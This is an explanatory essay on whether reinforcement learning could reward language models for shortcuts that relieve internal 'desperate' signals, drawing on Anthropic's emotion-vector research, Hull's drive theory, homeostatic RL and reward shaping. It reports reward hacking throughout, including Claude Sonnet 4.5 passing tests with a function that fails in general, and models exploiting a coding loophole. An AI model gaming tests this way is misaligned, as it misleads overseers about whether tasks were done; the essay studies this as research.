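# Could reinforcement learning reward shortcuts that relieve internal pressure states in language models?

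## The question, and how reinforcement learning trains a language model

In reinforcement learning, a computer system acts, a grader scores the result, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. AI companies use it late in the training of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. It is a large part of why these models have become good at mathematics and programming, but they sometimes learn to get high scores without doing the task. Researchers measuring models' internal activity have found that signals resembling desperation or frustration can rise while a model keeps failing and fall when it switches to an easier substitute. It is an open question whether training could turn that fall into an unintended reward. If it could, models would learn shortcuts more strongly than their scores alone explain, and better scoring might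 not be enough to prevent those shortcuts.

*Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a test of Anthropic's own model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had to write a function that adds up a list of numbers within a time limit too short for any honest solution. Its first function was correct but too slow. An internal signal for the concept "desperate", which the company was measuring, rose with each failure. The model then noticed that all the lists in the tests shared a mathematical property that allowed a much faster calculation, and the signal spiked as the model considered cheating. The new function passed the tests and the signal subsided, but the function didn't work for lists in general.

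This happened while Anthropic was testing the model rather than training it, so it didn't affect the model's later behavior. If it had happened in training, the trick would have earned full marks because the tests passed, and that alone would have strengthened it. Would the drop in the "desperate" signal have strengthened it further? And if a stricter grader had given the trick a zero but the signal had still fallen, would anything have made the model more likely to use the trick again?

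### From a score to a changed model

A language model takes in a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. It picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts. In reinforcement learning terms, the model is a policy, a rule for choosing the next action given the current state. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the standard definitions, in which the state is the prompt plus whatever the model has written so far and the action is the next token. The state therefore contains only text and doesn't include the model's internal condition.

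An attempt is one complete run at a task (researchers often say "rollout"). In the list-summing task, an attempt includes the first function, the failed tests, the rewrites and the final answer. The grader then gives the attempt a score, called the task reward. For code, the grader is often a program that runs the tests and gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. According to Yang and colleagues, the reward is typically zero at every step until the end, when the attempt gets a single score.

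A raw score is a poor guide to learning because passing an easy task means little. Training therefore uses the advantage, which is how much better an attempt scored than expected. In its simplest form, implemented in the RLHF Book's *Lecture 4*, the advantage is the score minus the batch average. In *Lecture 3* of the same course, Lambert explains that a positive advantage reinforces the action, a negative one suppresses it, and zero leaves it unchanged.

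Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the list-summing task. Two find the trick and pass, and the other six fail. The average reward is 0.25, so each passing attempt has an advantage of +0.75 and each failing one −0.25. The weight update then makes the tokens of the passing attempts more likely and those of the failing attempts less likely. In this simple form, every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, because the reward doesn't identify which line earned the pass. In a passing attempt, the slow first draft, the complaints about the time limit and the trick itself all get +0.75.

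Suppose that in one of the two passing attempts, the "desperate" signal climbs high and then drops sharply, while in the other the model spots the trick at once and the signal stays flat. Both attempts have an advantage of +0.75. A third attempt that ends in a trick the grader catches gets −0.25, however far the signal fell. The basic training calculation therefore doesn't include relief, the drop in the signal, so anyone who thinks relief acts as a reward has to explain how it enters training.

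A reward hack is an action that earns the task reward without doing what the task was meant to require. Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) write in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, a study from Anthropic, that the industry lacks a general solution to the problem. The usual cause is a grader that rewards the wrong thing, an explanation that doesn't involve internal pressure states. Yang and colleagues give the classic example of a boat-racing game in which the score came partly from collecting items. The trained agent circled a small area, picking up the same items repeatedly, and never finished the race.

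*Steering RL Training* offers a cleaner comparison, using a language model trained on coding tasks with a loophole that let it supply the function used to test its own answer. Models trained with the loophole exploited it about 79% of the time on the evaluation tasks. In another 14% of cases, they gave a correct answer but tried the override anyway. The untrained model, and a model trained on the same kind of task with the loophole closed, exploited it about 0% of the time. The models learned to use the loophole because training rewarded it, which explains the result without any internal pressure. Evidence for hidden reward would have to show an effect beyond this one.

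The newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks, according to a report covered in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026). A lower rate would be good news, but it would not show what causes the remaining cheating.

"Shortcut" is a broader term that covers any easier substitute for the intended solution, whether or not the grader rewards it. For example, a function that returns the right total only for lists of one number is a shortcut, even though it would get no reward under a decent set of tests. Unrewarded shortcuts are more informative for this question because the task reward cannot be strengthening them.

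### Reading and changing internal activity

To compute the probabilities for the next token, a language model first computes long lists of numbers, layer by layer. These numbers are its internal activity. Particular patterns in this activity, which researchers treat as directions, correspond to particular concepts. To find the patterns for emotions, called emotion vectors, Anthropic took 171 emotion words and had Claude write short stories about characters experiencing each emotion. It then fed the stories back through the model and recorded the activity characteristic of each word.

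A probe measures how strongly such a pattern is present at a given moment. In one of Anthropic's checks, a user says they have taken some Tylenol and asks for advice. When the researchers raised the dose towards life-threatening levels and changed nothing else, the "afraid" reading went up and the "calm" reading went down, so the probes respond to more than emotional vocabulary.

In steering, researchers add a pattern to the model's activity, or subtract it, and observe how its behaviour changes. On a set of coding tasks like the list-summing one, adding the "desperate" pattern increased reward hacking and adding the "calm" pattern reduced it. This is evidence of causation, whereas a probe alone shows only correlation. But steering of this kind tests the level of the signal before and during the choice, not a fall in the signal afterwards.

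A pressure state is an internal representation that rises with repeated failure and changes what the model does next. A signal that rises with failure but does not affect behaviour does not count. On the evidence above, the "desperate" vector meets this definition. The term does not imply feeling, and Anthropic says explicitly that its results do not show whether language models feel anything. A related term, functional welfare, also does not imply feeling. *Desiderata for functional welfare experiments on LLMs* defines it roughly as the dispositions and behaviours that express a model's representation of how well things are going relative to its goals. The same essay cites work in which Gemma 3, a Google model, acted increasingly frustrated as users rejected its answers over several turns, so the pattern is not unique to Claude.

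Relief here means only a fall in a pressure state, which can have a mundane explanation. Anthropic found that emotion vectors mostly encode the emotional content relevant to what the model is writing or about to write, rather than tracking its state over time. Once the output shows that all tests have passed, the model is writing about success, and activation of the "desperate" vector would drop for that reason alone. The open question is whether the drop has any further effect.

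### Four meanings of "hidden reward"

A hidden reward is anything other than the intended task reward that makes training strengthen a behaviour. The claim that relief acts as a hidden reward can mean four different things, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others. No published experiment appears to have tracked the whole process, in which pressure rises, something relieves it, and the model's habits change as a result.

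Most literally, rewarding relief means that relief enters the score or the update. An engineer could arrange this on purpose. Carneiro, in *Do Persona Vectors Track Sycophancy Under RL Fine-Tuning?*, a Stanford student project, made the training reward by combining a reading of a model's internal activity with another model's judgement of its answers, though the trait was sycophancy, not desperation. Training setups also commonly include terms besides the task reward, and relief could enter by accident only through a term of this kind. Lambert describes a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, computed from the two models' token probabilities. Yang and colleagues list extra rewards for length, format and style, and warn that every such addition gives the model one more thing to exploit. A penalty on long answers, for instance, would favour attempts that end a struggle early,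 but because they are short rather than because they bring relief. Relief is rewarded in this literal sense only if two attempts with the same task reward and different amounts of relief receive different updates because of the relief. The effect would be easiest to see where all eight attempts fail, because the task rewards then tie, every advantage is zero, and even a tiny term for relief would provide the only signal.

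A model could also learn to aim at relief even if relief is not part of the score. Training often produces aims that merely coincided with reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and that learned to run right. If relief usually accompanies passing the tests, a model might similarly learn to choose actions because they bring relief.

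However, an aim is more than a habit. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model can cheat by following a narrow rule, such as always marking difficult tests to be skipped, without ever reasoning about reward. Their experiment gave two copies of a model opposite beliefs about what the grader prefers and measured how closely their behaviour followed those beliefs. In checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3, the grader's supposed preference affected behaviour more late in training than early on. So reinforcement learning can make a model more sensitive to something other than the user's request, but in this experiment that was the grader's approval. For relief to be an aim, the model must in some way represent which actions will lower the pressure, and must choose those actions even when they lower its score. *AI Wellbeing* reports that models actively try to end bad states when given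 the chance, which suggests that relief may be an aim but doesn't show whether training on task rewards produced that tendency.

The essay *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* proposes that when an attempt succeeds, training also strengthens any pressure-driven habits that occurred in it. Relief plays little part in this mechanism. The essay argues that models learn most from tasks they would probably fail in a single try but pass at least once in 64. Success on such a task often follows a long struggle, during which the "desperate" signal is presumably high. Even a perfect grader would not prevent the problem, because the update strengthens the whole attempt, including any inclination to cut corners that was active on the way to an honest answer.

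The essay describes itself as speculative, and its main support is an experiment called *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*. Researchers collected answers from a model that had permission to game incorrect tests, discarded every answer that did so, and trained a model on the rest without the permission. It still hacked far more often than the baseline. But that training used a fixed set of filtered answers, whereas reinforcement learning with advantages also pushes against failed attempts. Suppose the list-summing task has a looser time limit so that honest solutions exist, the grader catches every trick, and two of eight attempts pass. If pressure was equally high in all eight, the two pushes of +0.75 and the six of −0.25 add up to zero, and whatever the attempts have in common should roughly cancel out. Penalizing the caught tricks also directly discourages cheating. For training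 to reinforce pressure-driven habits, those habits must be more strongly present in the winning attempts than in the losing ones, or the update must spread less evenly. A commenter on the essay objected that any intelligent agent should try unusual things when the usual ones have failed, so the fault may lie in what the model is willing to try.

The argument requires pressure to arise during training, and there is at least some evidence that it does. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the report released with the model, mentions that staff sometimes used signs of negative affect to find and fix badly framed training tasks.

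Lastly, relief may guide choices within a single attempt, without changing the weights. A model that has found the trick for the list-summing task might stop looking for an honest method because the "desperate" signal has dropped. The same system card describes a failed proof in which the signal fell when the model committed to a trivial case and spiked when it briefly doubted that approach. If relief is guiding the choice, holding the signal high after the model adopts a shortcut should make it resume searching, even though the text so far is unchanged. This is not strictly a hidden reward, since nothing is trained, but it can still affect ordinary training. If relief makes a model stick with shortcuts more often, and the grader rewards some of them, the task reward will strengthen those shortcuts even if relief plays no part in the update.

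## Relief, curiosity and other internal rewards in animals and designed agents

In 1943 the American psychologist Clark Hull proposed drive reduction theory. It holds that a bodily need, such as a lack of food, produces a drive, an unpleasant state that pushes the animal to act. A fall in the drive then strengthens whatever the animal did just before, so in this theory food is rewarding because it ends hunger, not because it tastes good. According to *Humans have a basic physical and psychological need to move the body*, the theory holds that the need soon returns and the animal repeats what worked last time, which forms a habit. The claim that relief acts as a hidden reward in language models is very close to this theory, with the "desperate" signal in place of hunger and a shortcut in place of eating.

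Psychologists call this kind of learning negative reinforcement. "Negative" means that something is taken away. The behaviour gets stronger, which is the opposite of what punishment does. According to *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (Berridge, 2018), drives and their reduction dominated thinking about reward from 1900 to the 1970s.

Relief became particularly important in experiments on avoidance. In early work by the Russian physiologist Vladimir Bekhterev, a dog learned to lift its leg at a signal that came before a shock. *Avoidance learning*, a review of the field, points out that this was a voluntary movement chosen by the experimenter, and that making it cancelled the shock. Researchers had taken it for a reflex, like the salivation of Pavlov's dogs. In a typical later experiment, a rat hears a tone and can avoid the coming shock by moving to another part of the box. Rats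 learn to do this, and *Safety out of control* explains why that puzzled theorists. A rat that moves in time gets no shock, but animals go without shocks nearly all the time, so it was unclear how the absence of one could reinforce anything.

The psychologist O. H. Mowrer's answer was the two-factor theory, which *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis* says still guides the study of avoidance. The rat first learns to fear the tone. Moving then reduces the fear, and the reduction reinforces moving. Someone who recorded only the food and shocks in the box would see a behaviour growing stronger with no visible reward. This is probably the closest thing in animal psychology to a hidden reward. But the rat might move out of habit rather than to feel relief. Psychologists test for habit separately, by making an outcome worthless and seeing whether the animal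 still works for it.

### The evidence against Hull

How rewarding food is depends on how it enters the body, which wouldn't be the case if reward were simply drive reduction. Food injected into a vein lowers the need as much as food eaten, but animals don't find it rewarding, and in some experiments food delivered through a tube to the stomach isn't rewarding either. Animals also work for saccharin, which tastes sweet but has no calories and so can't reduce a need for food. Keramati and Gutkin (2014) discuss both problems with the drive-reduction account in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*.

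Curiosity was another difficulty for Hull's theory. Di Domenico and Ryan (2017), in *The Emerging Neuroscience of Intrinsic Motivation*, recount how Harry Harlow gave rhesus monkeys mechanical puzzles and found that they kept playing with them without external reward. When he introduced rewards, the monkeys explored the puzzles less spontaneously. Hull's followers tried to save the theory by adding exploratory drives. But exploring doesn't much resemble eating until full, and animals often act to increase such a drive instead of reducing it. A psychoanalytic version, in which exploration reduces anxiety about new things, fails similarly because curious animals and people seek novelty.

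Berridge thinks the most compelling evidence against Hull's theory may have come from experiments in the 1960s, in which researchers stimulated animals' brains with electrodes. Stimulation at some sites made rats eat, so on Hull's theory it should have been unpleasant, yet the rats would work to switch it on. Rats will also work for stimulation of the brain's dopamine pathways, and Di Domenico and Ryan describe them searching and sniffing frantically when they get it, rather than looking relieved.

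The dispute isn't quite over. Stimulating certain neurons in the hypothalamus, a brain region that regulates hunger and thirst, makes mice eat. One research group found that mice later avoided a flavour they had tasted during the stimulation, which suggests that the induced hunger was unpleasant. But another group found that mice would work to turn the same neurons on. The evidence so far suggests that mice work to turn thirst neurons off. Berridge accepts that intense hunger and thirst can be unpleasant, but expects further experiments to separate the push to eat or drink from the unpleasantness.

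The same separation is possible in language models. The "desperate" pattern could push Claude towards reward hacking without its end being rewarding.

### Homeostatic reinforcement learning

Keramati and Gutkin revived Hull's idea in mathematical form as homeostatic reinforcement learning. The theory starts from homeostasis, the body's tendency to keep variables such as temperature and blood sugar within narrow limits. Each variable has a preferred level, called its setpoint. The drive, D, is the distance between the body's current state and the setpoints. It equals the m-th root of the sum of the variables' gaps from their setpoints, each raised to the power n. When n and m are both 2, this is ordinary straight-line distance.

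The reward for an action is how far it reduces the drive:

r = D(now) − D(next)

An action that brings the body closer to its setpoints earns a positive reward, and one that moves it further away earns a negative reward of the same size. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then learns from this reward.

When n is greater than m and both are above 1, the theory reproduces some familiar facts about animals. Suppose that n is 4, m is 2 and the animal lacks only food, so the drive is the square of the shortfall. A unit of food that cuts the shortfall from 8 to 7 gives a reward of 64 − 49 = 15, while one that cuts it from 2 to 1 gives only 3, so food is worth more to a hungrier animal. Under the same conditions on n and m, an unrelated need, such as thirst, reduces the value of food. The agent also avoids risk, because one large deviation raises the drive more than several small ones.

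The theory's main result concerns an agent that discounts the future, which means that it multiplies a reward by a number γ (gamma), below 1, for every step it has to wait. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 is worth 9 one step later and 8.1 two steps later. Keramati and Gutkin prove that for such an agent, collecting the most discounted reward and suffering the least discounted drive are the same goal. Write D₀ for the drive at the start, D₁ for the drive after one step, and so on. The total discounted reward is

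(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

D₁ appears twice, once with a weight of −1 and once with a weight of γ. D₂ appears with weights of −γ and γ², and the pattern continues. Collecting the terms gives

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent can't change its starting drive, D₀. The expression in the second pair of brackets is the total discounted drive, and its multiplier, 1 − γ, is positive. So maximizing the total reward also minimizes the total discounted drive.

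Without discounting, γ is 1, so the second term vanishes and the total is D₀ minus the final drive. Keramati and Gutkin compare this to a walk on a hill between a fixed drop-off point and a fixed pickup point, where height stands for drive. Someone who cares more about height in the near future will go straight down and stay at the bottom for as long as possible. Someone who gives every moment equal weight can cross the summit, since every climb is cancelled by a descent. For an animal, a drive as high as the summit might be fatal, so the theory gives a reason why animals discount the future.

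### A shortcut that wins by being quick

Two paths through a difficult task illustrate the role of discounting. Suppose a pressure state starts at 8 and the agent's only reward is relief, computed with Keramati and Gutkin's formula. A shortcut immediately lowers the pressure to 1, where it stays because the problem isn't solved. Honest work leaves the pressure at 8 for two steps and then lowers it to 0.

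| | Shortcut | Honest work |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure at the start and after each step | 8, 1, 1, 1 | 8, 8, 8, 0 |
| Relief at each step | 7, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 8 |
| Total relief, no discounting | 7 | 8 |
| Total relief, γ = 0.9 | 7 | 0.9 × 0.9 × 8 = 6.48 |
| Total later pressure, γ = 0.9, if the final level lasts forever | 10 | 15.2 |

Without discounting, honest work earns more reward than the shortcut, 8 to 7. With a discount of 0.9, the shortcut earns more, 7 to 6.48, because its smaller relief comes sooner. Keramati and Gutkin's proof covers only paths that end at the setpoint, which the shortcut never reaches, but their equation still works if the final pressure lasts forever. It gives 8 − 0.1 × 10 = 7 for the shortcut and 8 − 0.1 × 15.2 = 6.48 for honest work.

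The result is sensitive to the numbers. If honest work took one fewer step, it would earn 7.2, more than the shortcut. If γ were 0.99, honest work could leave the pressure at 8 for up to 13 steps before succeeding and still earn more. The simplest kind of language model training, which gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, has no such discounting. If relief were somehow part of the score there, a fast shortcut would score no higher than slower work that resolved the pressure completely.

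But honest work may fail. If it succeeds half the time and otherwise leaves the pressure at 8, its undiscounted relief averages only 4, far less than the shortcut provides. Honest work provides more relief only if it succeeds more than 87.5% of the time. In Anthropic's list-summing test, no honest solution could meet the time limit, so a reward for relief would have favoured the trick however heavily future relief was discounted. Discounting matters mainly when honest work is slow but dependable, because on nearly impossible tasks a reward for relief favours shortcuts even without it.

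### Relief that makes no difference

A small change to the formula removes the preference. The mathematics comes from reward shaping, in which a designer adds extra rewards to guide an agent towards a distant goal. The agent can learn to collect these extra rewards instead of reaching the goal. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) shows which extra rewards avoid this problem.

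Their method gives every state a number, called its potential and written Φ (phi). Moving from one state to the next then earns a bonus of

γΦ(next) − Φ(now)

They proved that adding such a bonus leaves the best policy unchanged. In lecture slides on the paper, Klassen (2016) goes through the proof step by step, using the value of an action, which is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and then does the best it can. The bonus lowers the value of every action available in a state by the same amount, the potential of that state. If one action was worth 10 and another 7, and the potential is 3, they are now worth 7 and 4, so the first action is still better by the same margin.

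To apply this to relief, the potential can be the negative of the pressure, D. The bonus is then D(now) − γD(next), which differs from Keramati and Gutkin's reward only in the γ. With γ = 0.9, the two steps of honest work that leave the pressure at 8 each give a bonus of 8 − 7.2 = 0.8, and the last step gives 8. After discounting, the total is 0.8 + 0.72 + 6.48 = 8. The shortcut gives 8 − 0.9 = 7.1 on its first step and 0.1 on each later step while the pressure stays at 1. Those later bonuses add up to 0.9 after discounting, so the shortcut also totals 8. Even an agent that stays at 8 forever gets a total of 8, so the bonus still rewards relief but doesn't favor any of these paths over the others.

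Keramati and Gutkin's reward favours the shortcut because it penalises the agent at every step for remaining under pressure. This reward equals the neutral bonus minus (1 − γ)D(next), and the subtracted term here is one tenth of the remaining pressure. These penalties total 1 for the shortcut and 1.52 for honest work, reducing their total rewards from 8 each to 7 and 6.48. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) also note the homeostatic theory's connection to reward shaping in their review, *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*.

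The theorem requires that the potential depend only on the state, not on how the agent got there, and that the discount in the bonus match the one used in learning. Without discounting, Klassen's version also requires that every policy eventually reach a final state where rewards stop and the potential is zero. Ng, Harada and Russell showed that this form of bonus is necessary as well as sufficient. Without further assumptions about the tasks, any other added reward can make a worse policy look best in some task.

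Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows that final states also cause trouble when rewards are discounted. If a run ends after N steps, the bonuses change its total by γᴺΦ(end) − Φ(start). The starting potential is the same whatever the agent does, but the final one depends on where the agent ends up. In Grześ's example, one goal gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, while another gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000. At a discount of 0.9, entering the first goal brings 100 + 0.9 × 10 = 109 and entering the second brings 0.9 × 1,000 = 900, so the agent learns to prefer the worthless goal. Grześ solves this by treating the potential as zero in whatever state a run ends.

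The same thing happens with the two paths above if the run stops after three steps. The shortcut's small rewards then end early, so it totals about 7.27, while honest work still gets 8. Counting the shortcut's final pressure as zero brings its total back to 8. This matters in practice because a language model's attempt always ends. Any relief term that used the last pressure reading without this correction would favour attempts that end with low pressure, whether or not the low pressure was justified.

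Neutral bonuses can still affect how an agent learns. Wiewiora (2011) proved that for several common algorithms, an agent with potential-based bonuses makes the same updates as an agent that has no bonuses but starts with different estimates of each action's value. Ng, Harada and Russell intended this effect, and they found that good potentials could shorten learning substantially. A misleading potential might slow learning, and an agent whose training stopped early could retain some of the bias. A neutral relief term might therefore change which behaviour the agent tries first, even though it wouldn't change which behaviour is best.

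### Paying for falls and ignoring rises

All the formulas so far penalize the agent when pressure rises. Removing that penalty creates a much worse problem, because the agent can then gain reward by creating pressure in order to relieve it. Suppose each fall in pressure earns a reward equal to its size. The agent can use the shortcut to go from 8 to 1 and earn 7, do something that sends the pressure back up to 8, and then earn another 7. If each round takes two steps and γ is 0.9, repeating this forever is worth about 36.8, compared with 6.48 for finishing the honest work and stopping.

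Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm ran into this problem in 1998 when they trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle towards a goal. They rewarded it for getting closer but didn't penalise it for moving away, and it learned to ride in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around the starting point. Klassen gives a simplified version in which each step earns −1, reaching the goal earns 100 and a step in the right direction earns a bonus of 3. One step forward and one step back earn a total of 1, so without discounting, an agent that goes back and forth for long enough earns more than the reward for reaching the goal. If each backward step also loses an extra 3, the round trip earns −2, the ordinary penalty for two steps.

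Keramati and Gutkin's reward doesn't have this flaw. Raising the pressure from 1 to 8 and bringing it back down brings an immediate penalty of 7 and a discounted reward of 6.3 a step later, for a net loss of 0.7. The two kinds of relief reward would therefore affect behaviour differently. If training rewarded a language model only for falls in pressure, one would expect it to drift towards getting into difficulty, for example by writing code that fails and then fixing it. If training also penalised rises equally, the model would have no such incentive. An increase in shortcuts after training wouldn't by itself show which kind of reward was used.

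### When the estimate of relief is wrong

Keramati and Gutkin also had to account for the findings that discredited Hull's theory. An animal can't know at the first mouthful how much a meal will reduce its hunger. They propose that the animal estimates this reduction from taste and smell, and that the estimate determines the reward. Food injected into a vein has no taste, so the estimated relief is zero and the injection isn't rewarding. Saccharin tastes like something nourishing, so the animal overestimates the relief it will bring.

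Their evidence includes a 1969 experiment with thirsty animals that had learned to peck a green key for water. The experimenter then disconnected the green key and introduced a yellow one. For one group, the yellow key delivered water to the mouth, and those animals quickly switched to it. For the other group, it delivered the same amount straight to the stomach, and those animals never switched, although the water would have relieved their thirst. When the experimenter mixed the two routes, the total amount of water determined when the animals stopped, so the route affected learning but not satiation.

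The theory also accounts for animals that act before they are in need, which Hull couldn't explain. Ethanol injections lower a rat's body temperature. In a 1980 experiment, rats received a distinctive cue before each daily injection. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared, because the rats had learned to warm up when the cue appeared. On the ninth day the cue came without the ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal. A simulated agent, rewarded only for reducing its drive, learned the same response. An agent that adds up reward over time can accept a deviation now to prevent a larger one later.

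Keramati and Gutkin's proof assumes that estimates of relief are right on average, and they note that behaviour can go badly wrong if the estimates are biased. To model overeating, they add a bonus for very tasty food that doesn't depend on need. The simulated agent then keeps eating past its setpoint and settles at a permanently higher level. A shortcut that looks like success could act like saccharin for a language model, since passing tests can lower the pressure signal whether or not the code works.

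The theory doesn't cover some rewards, including social rewards and novelty. Keramati and Gutkin say that extending it to rewards that don't depend on a bodily variable is still a key challenge. Harlow's monkeys are therefore as much of a problem for the new theory as they were for Hull's.

### Curiosity and the noisy TV

Designers of artificial agents have handled novelty separately, with intrinsic rewards, which the agent computes from its own internal quantities, such as surprise. Moerland, Broekens and Jonker (2017), in *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots*, contrast curiosity with an ordinary reward for food. The food reward depends on there being food in the environment, whereas curiosity can arise anywhere because it depends on the agent's history and what it has learned so far.

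The usual way to build a curious agent is to have it predict what it will observe after each action and reward it when its predictions are wrong. For example, a corridor the agent has never entered produces large errors and so large rewards. As the agent explores the corridor, its predictions improve, the reward shrinks and the agent moves on. This helps in tasks where the real reward is so rare that an agent acting at random might never find it.

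The method has a well-known weakness called the noisy TV problem. Suppose the agent comes across a screen showing random static. Each dot is black (0) or white (1) with equal probability, so the best possible prediction is 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 for every dot in every frame. The screen therefore keeps producing reward after the corridor no longer does, and an agent that pursues prediction error can stop in front of the screen and explore nothing else. The designer intended prediction error to measure learning, but with static the error stays high even though the agent has nothing more to learn.

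One remedy is to reward progress, meaning the fall in prediction error as the agent learns. Static then brings no reward, because the error never falls. Like relief, this reward is the level before minus the level after, so it again matters whether the agent is also penalized when the level rises. If it isn't, an agent that could forget what it had learned might get more reward by learning it again.

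Keramati and Gutkin show that their homeostatic drive can be read as surprise, in the technical sense of how improbable an internal state is for a creature of that kind. Their agent earns reward when this surprise falls, whereas a curious agent earns reward when its observations surprise it. The first kind of surprise concerns the body and the second concerns the outside world, but comparing them shows that whether a rise in an internal quantity counts as good or bad depends on how someone connects it to the reward, not on the quantity itself. Yoshida and colleagues think that one agent could usefully have both a homeostatic drive and curiosity, with curiosity helping it find ways to meet its needs.

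Researchers have also built agents whose intrinsic reward is learned. In a common arrangement, an inner process trains the agent on the task reward plus an intrinsic reward computed by a second network. An outer process then adjusts the second network so that agents trained on its output do better at the task. Nobody specifies what the intrinsic reward should respond to, so it could in principle come to respond to something like relief. This is the closest that designed agents come to developing a hidden reward for themselves. But the designer still included an intrinsic reward in the agent's update, and learning only determined what that reward responds to.

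### Why the analogy with language models is limited

In all these artificial agents, a person wrote the code that turns an internal signal into a reward. Yoshida and colleagues observe that in standard reinforcement learning the designer decides the rewards in advance. Homeostatic agents compute their rewards internally, but a researcher still chooses the variables, their setpoints and the shape of the drive. Artificial emotions are also designed. Moerland and colleagues reviewed 52 papers on emotion in reinforcement learning agents and stress that the agents don't learn their emotions. Designers derive the emotions from quantities the algorithm already has, such as its estimates of future reward.

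These systems therefore show what follows if relief is part of the reward, but they can't show that relief will become part of it on its own. The shortcut's advantage of 7 to 6.48 is not evidence about a model whose training never calculates either number.

Although nobody designed animals, evolution gave them physical connections between bodily need and learning, and physiologists have identified some of these. Keramati and Gutkin describe neurons in the hypothalamus that respond to hunger and excite the dopamine neurons thought to carry the brain's learning signal. The dopamine neurons also have receptors for ghrelin, leptin and insulin, hormones that reflect hunger and the body's energy stores. To show a similar connection in a language model, someone would have to find a route from the pressure state to the weight update.

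Bodily needs also last in a way that a model's signals may not. Hunger remains until the animal eats, and it gets worse if the animal does nothing. *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues, 2024) added this worsening to the theory, which had originally held the body's state fixed while the agent was inactive. Claude's emotion vectors instead mostly follow the text at hand, so there may be no stored quantity that stays high until something resolves it, and nobody has identified a setpoint that the model's behaviour works to maintain.

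The missing connection between internal states and reward can be built. Some researchers already do this deliberately by training language models on the models' own confidence, which puts an internal estimate directly into the reward.

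## Signs of pressure inside language models and their link to shortcuts

Nobody designed a drive into Claude, so researchers have to measure its "desperate" signal, change it and watch what the model does to find out whether the signal works at all like hunger. Anthropic's experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5 are the best evidence that such a signal can lead to shortcuts, but the company's later work on another Claude model makes that link less clear.

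### Building an emotion vector

Anthropic had Claude write 12 one-paragraph stories for each combination of its 171 emotion words and 100 topics, which made 1,200 stories per emotion and about 205,000 in all. The researchers read a small random sample to check that the stories contained the right emotion.

The researchers recorded the model's activity on each story and averaged it over all tokens except the first 49, because a story can take a few sentences to reveal its emotion. They then averaged the results for all the stories about desperation to get one list of numbers for "desperate". Much of that list has nothing to do with desperation, because the model also represents that the text is English prose and short fiction. The researchers therefore subtracted the average over all the emotions, which leaves whatever distinguishes desperate stories from the others.

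The resulting vectors still sometimes responded to things unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, the researchers ran emotionally neutral transcripts through the model and found the directions in which its activity varied most, taking enough of them to account for half the variation. They then removed those directions from every emotion vector. Suppose the activity consisted of just two numbers, and the "desperate" average differed from the overall average by 3 in the first and 4 in the second. If neutral transcripts varied mainly in the first number, the researchers would discard the 3 and keep the 4. This step reduced noise, but the main findings held without it.

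The researchers take a reading by measuring how far the model's activity at a given token points along the vector. Most published readings come from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, where the activity reflects the emotion that will influence the next words.

*Fable and Mythos Model Welfare*, a review of later Claude models, quotes a critic who considers building the vectors from stories a big flaw, because a model's own emotions may differ from those it gives to characters. Anthropic got similar results with vectors built from dialogues, although written dialogues also depict emotions. The objection matters more for questions about welfare than about shortcuts, because researchers can test whether the "desperate" vector makes the model cheat even if it captures only role-played desperation.

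### What the vectors respond to

Anthropic also tried messages that imply an emotion without naming it. In one, the user had been out of work for 18 months, had no savings left and had just received an eviction notice. In another version of the Tylenol test, the user said they felt great and their pain was gone. The model's early layers showed no clear difference between doses of 1,000 and 8,000 milligrams, but in later layers the "terrified" reading was much higher for the larger dose, despite the cheerful wording.

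The vectors also affect what Claude says it prefers. The researchers offered it every pairing of 64 activities and turned its choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Activities with a high "blissful" reading tended to score well (a correlation of 0.71), and those with a high "hostile" reading tended to score badly (−0.74). Adding the "blissful" vector while Claude read about an activity raised the activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. But Claude was choosing between descriptions of activities, which is different from acting to escape a state it is already in.

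The readings mostly reflect the current passage. Anthropic wrote eight messages in which the user's mood should differ from the mood of a good reply. The readings just before Claude's reply strongly predicted the emotion in the reply (0.87) but had almost no correlation with the readings at the end of the user's message (0.11). A high "desperate" reading in a coding session may therefore partly reflect what Claude is about to write.

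Earlier context has some lasting effect. In one test, two versions of a message about planning an anniversary party differed only in whether the user said the marriage had lately been "really hard" or "really good". Activity in the later layers still differed between the versions during the identical text, especially just before the reply. Claude can also attend to its activity on earlier tokens. Anthropic found no sign of an emotional state held in persistent activity, but notes that the model could track one this way. A fall in the current "desperate" reading therefore doesn't mean that the earlier struggle has stopped influencing the model.

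### Desperation, calm and cheating

No honest solution can meet the requirements of the list-summing task or the others in its set, so any attempt that passes all the tests must have gamed them. Steering toward "desperate" increased cheating on these tasks and steering toward "calm" reduced it, which shows that the signal isn't just a by-product of failing.

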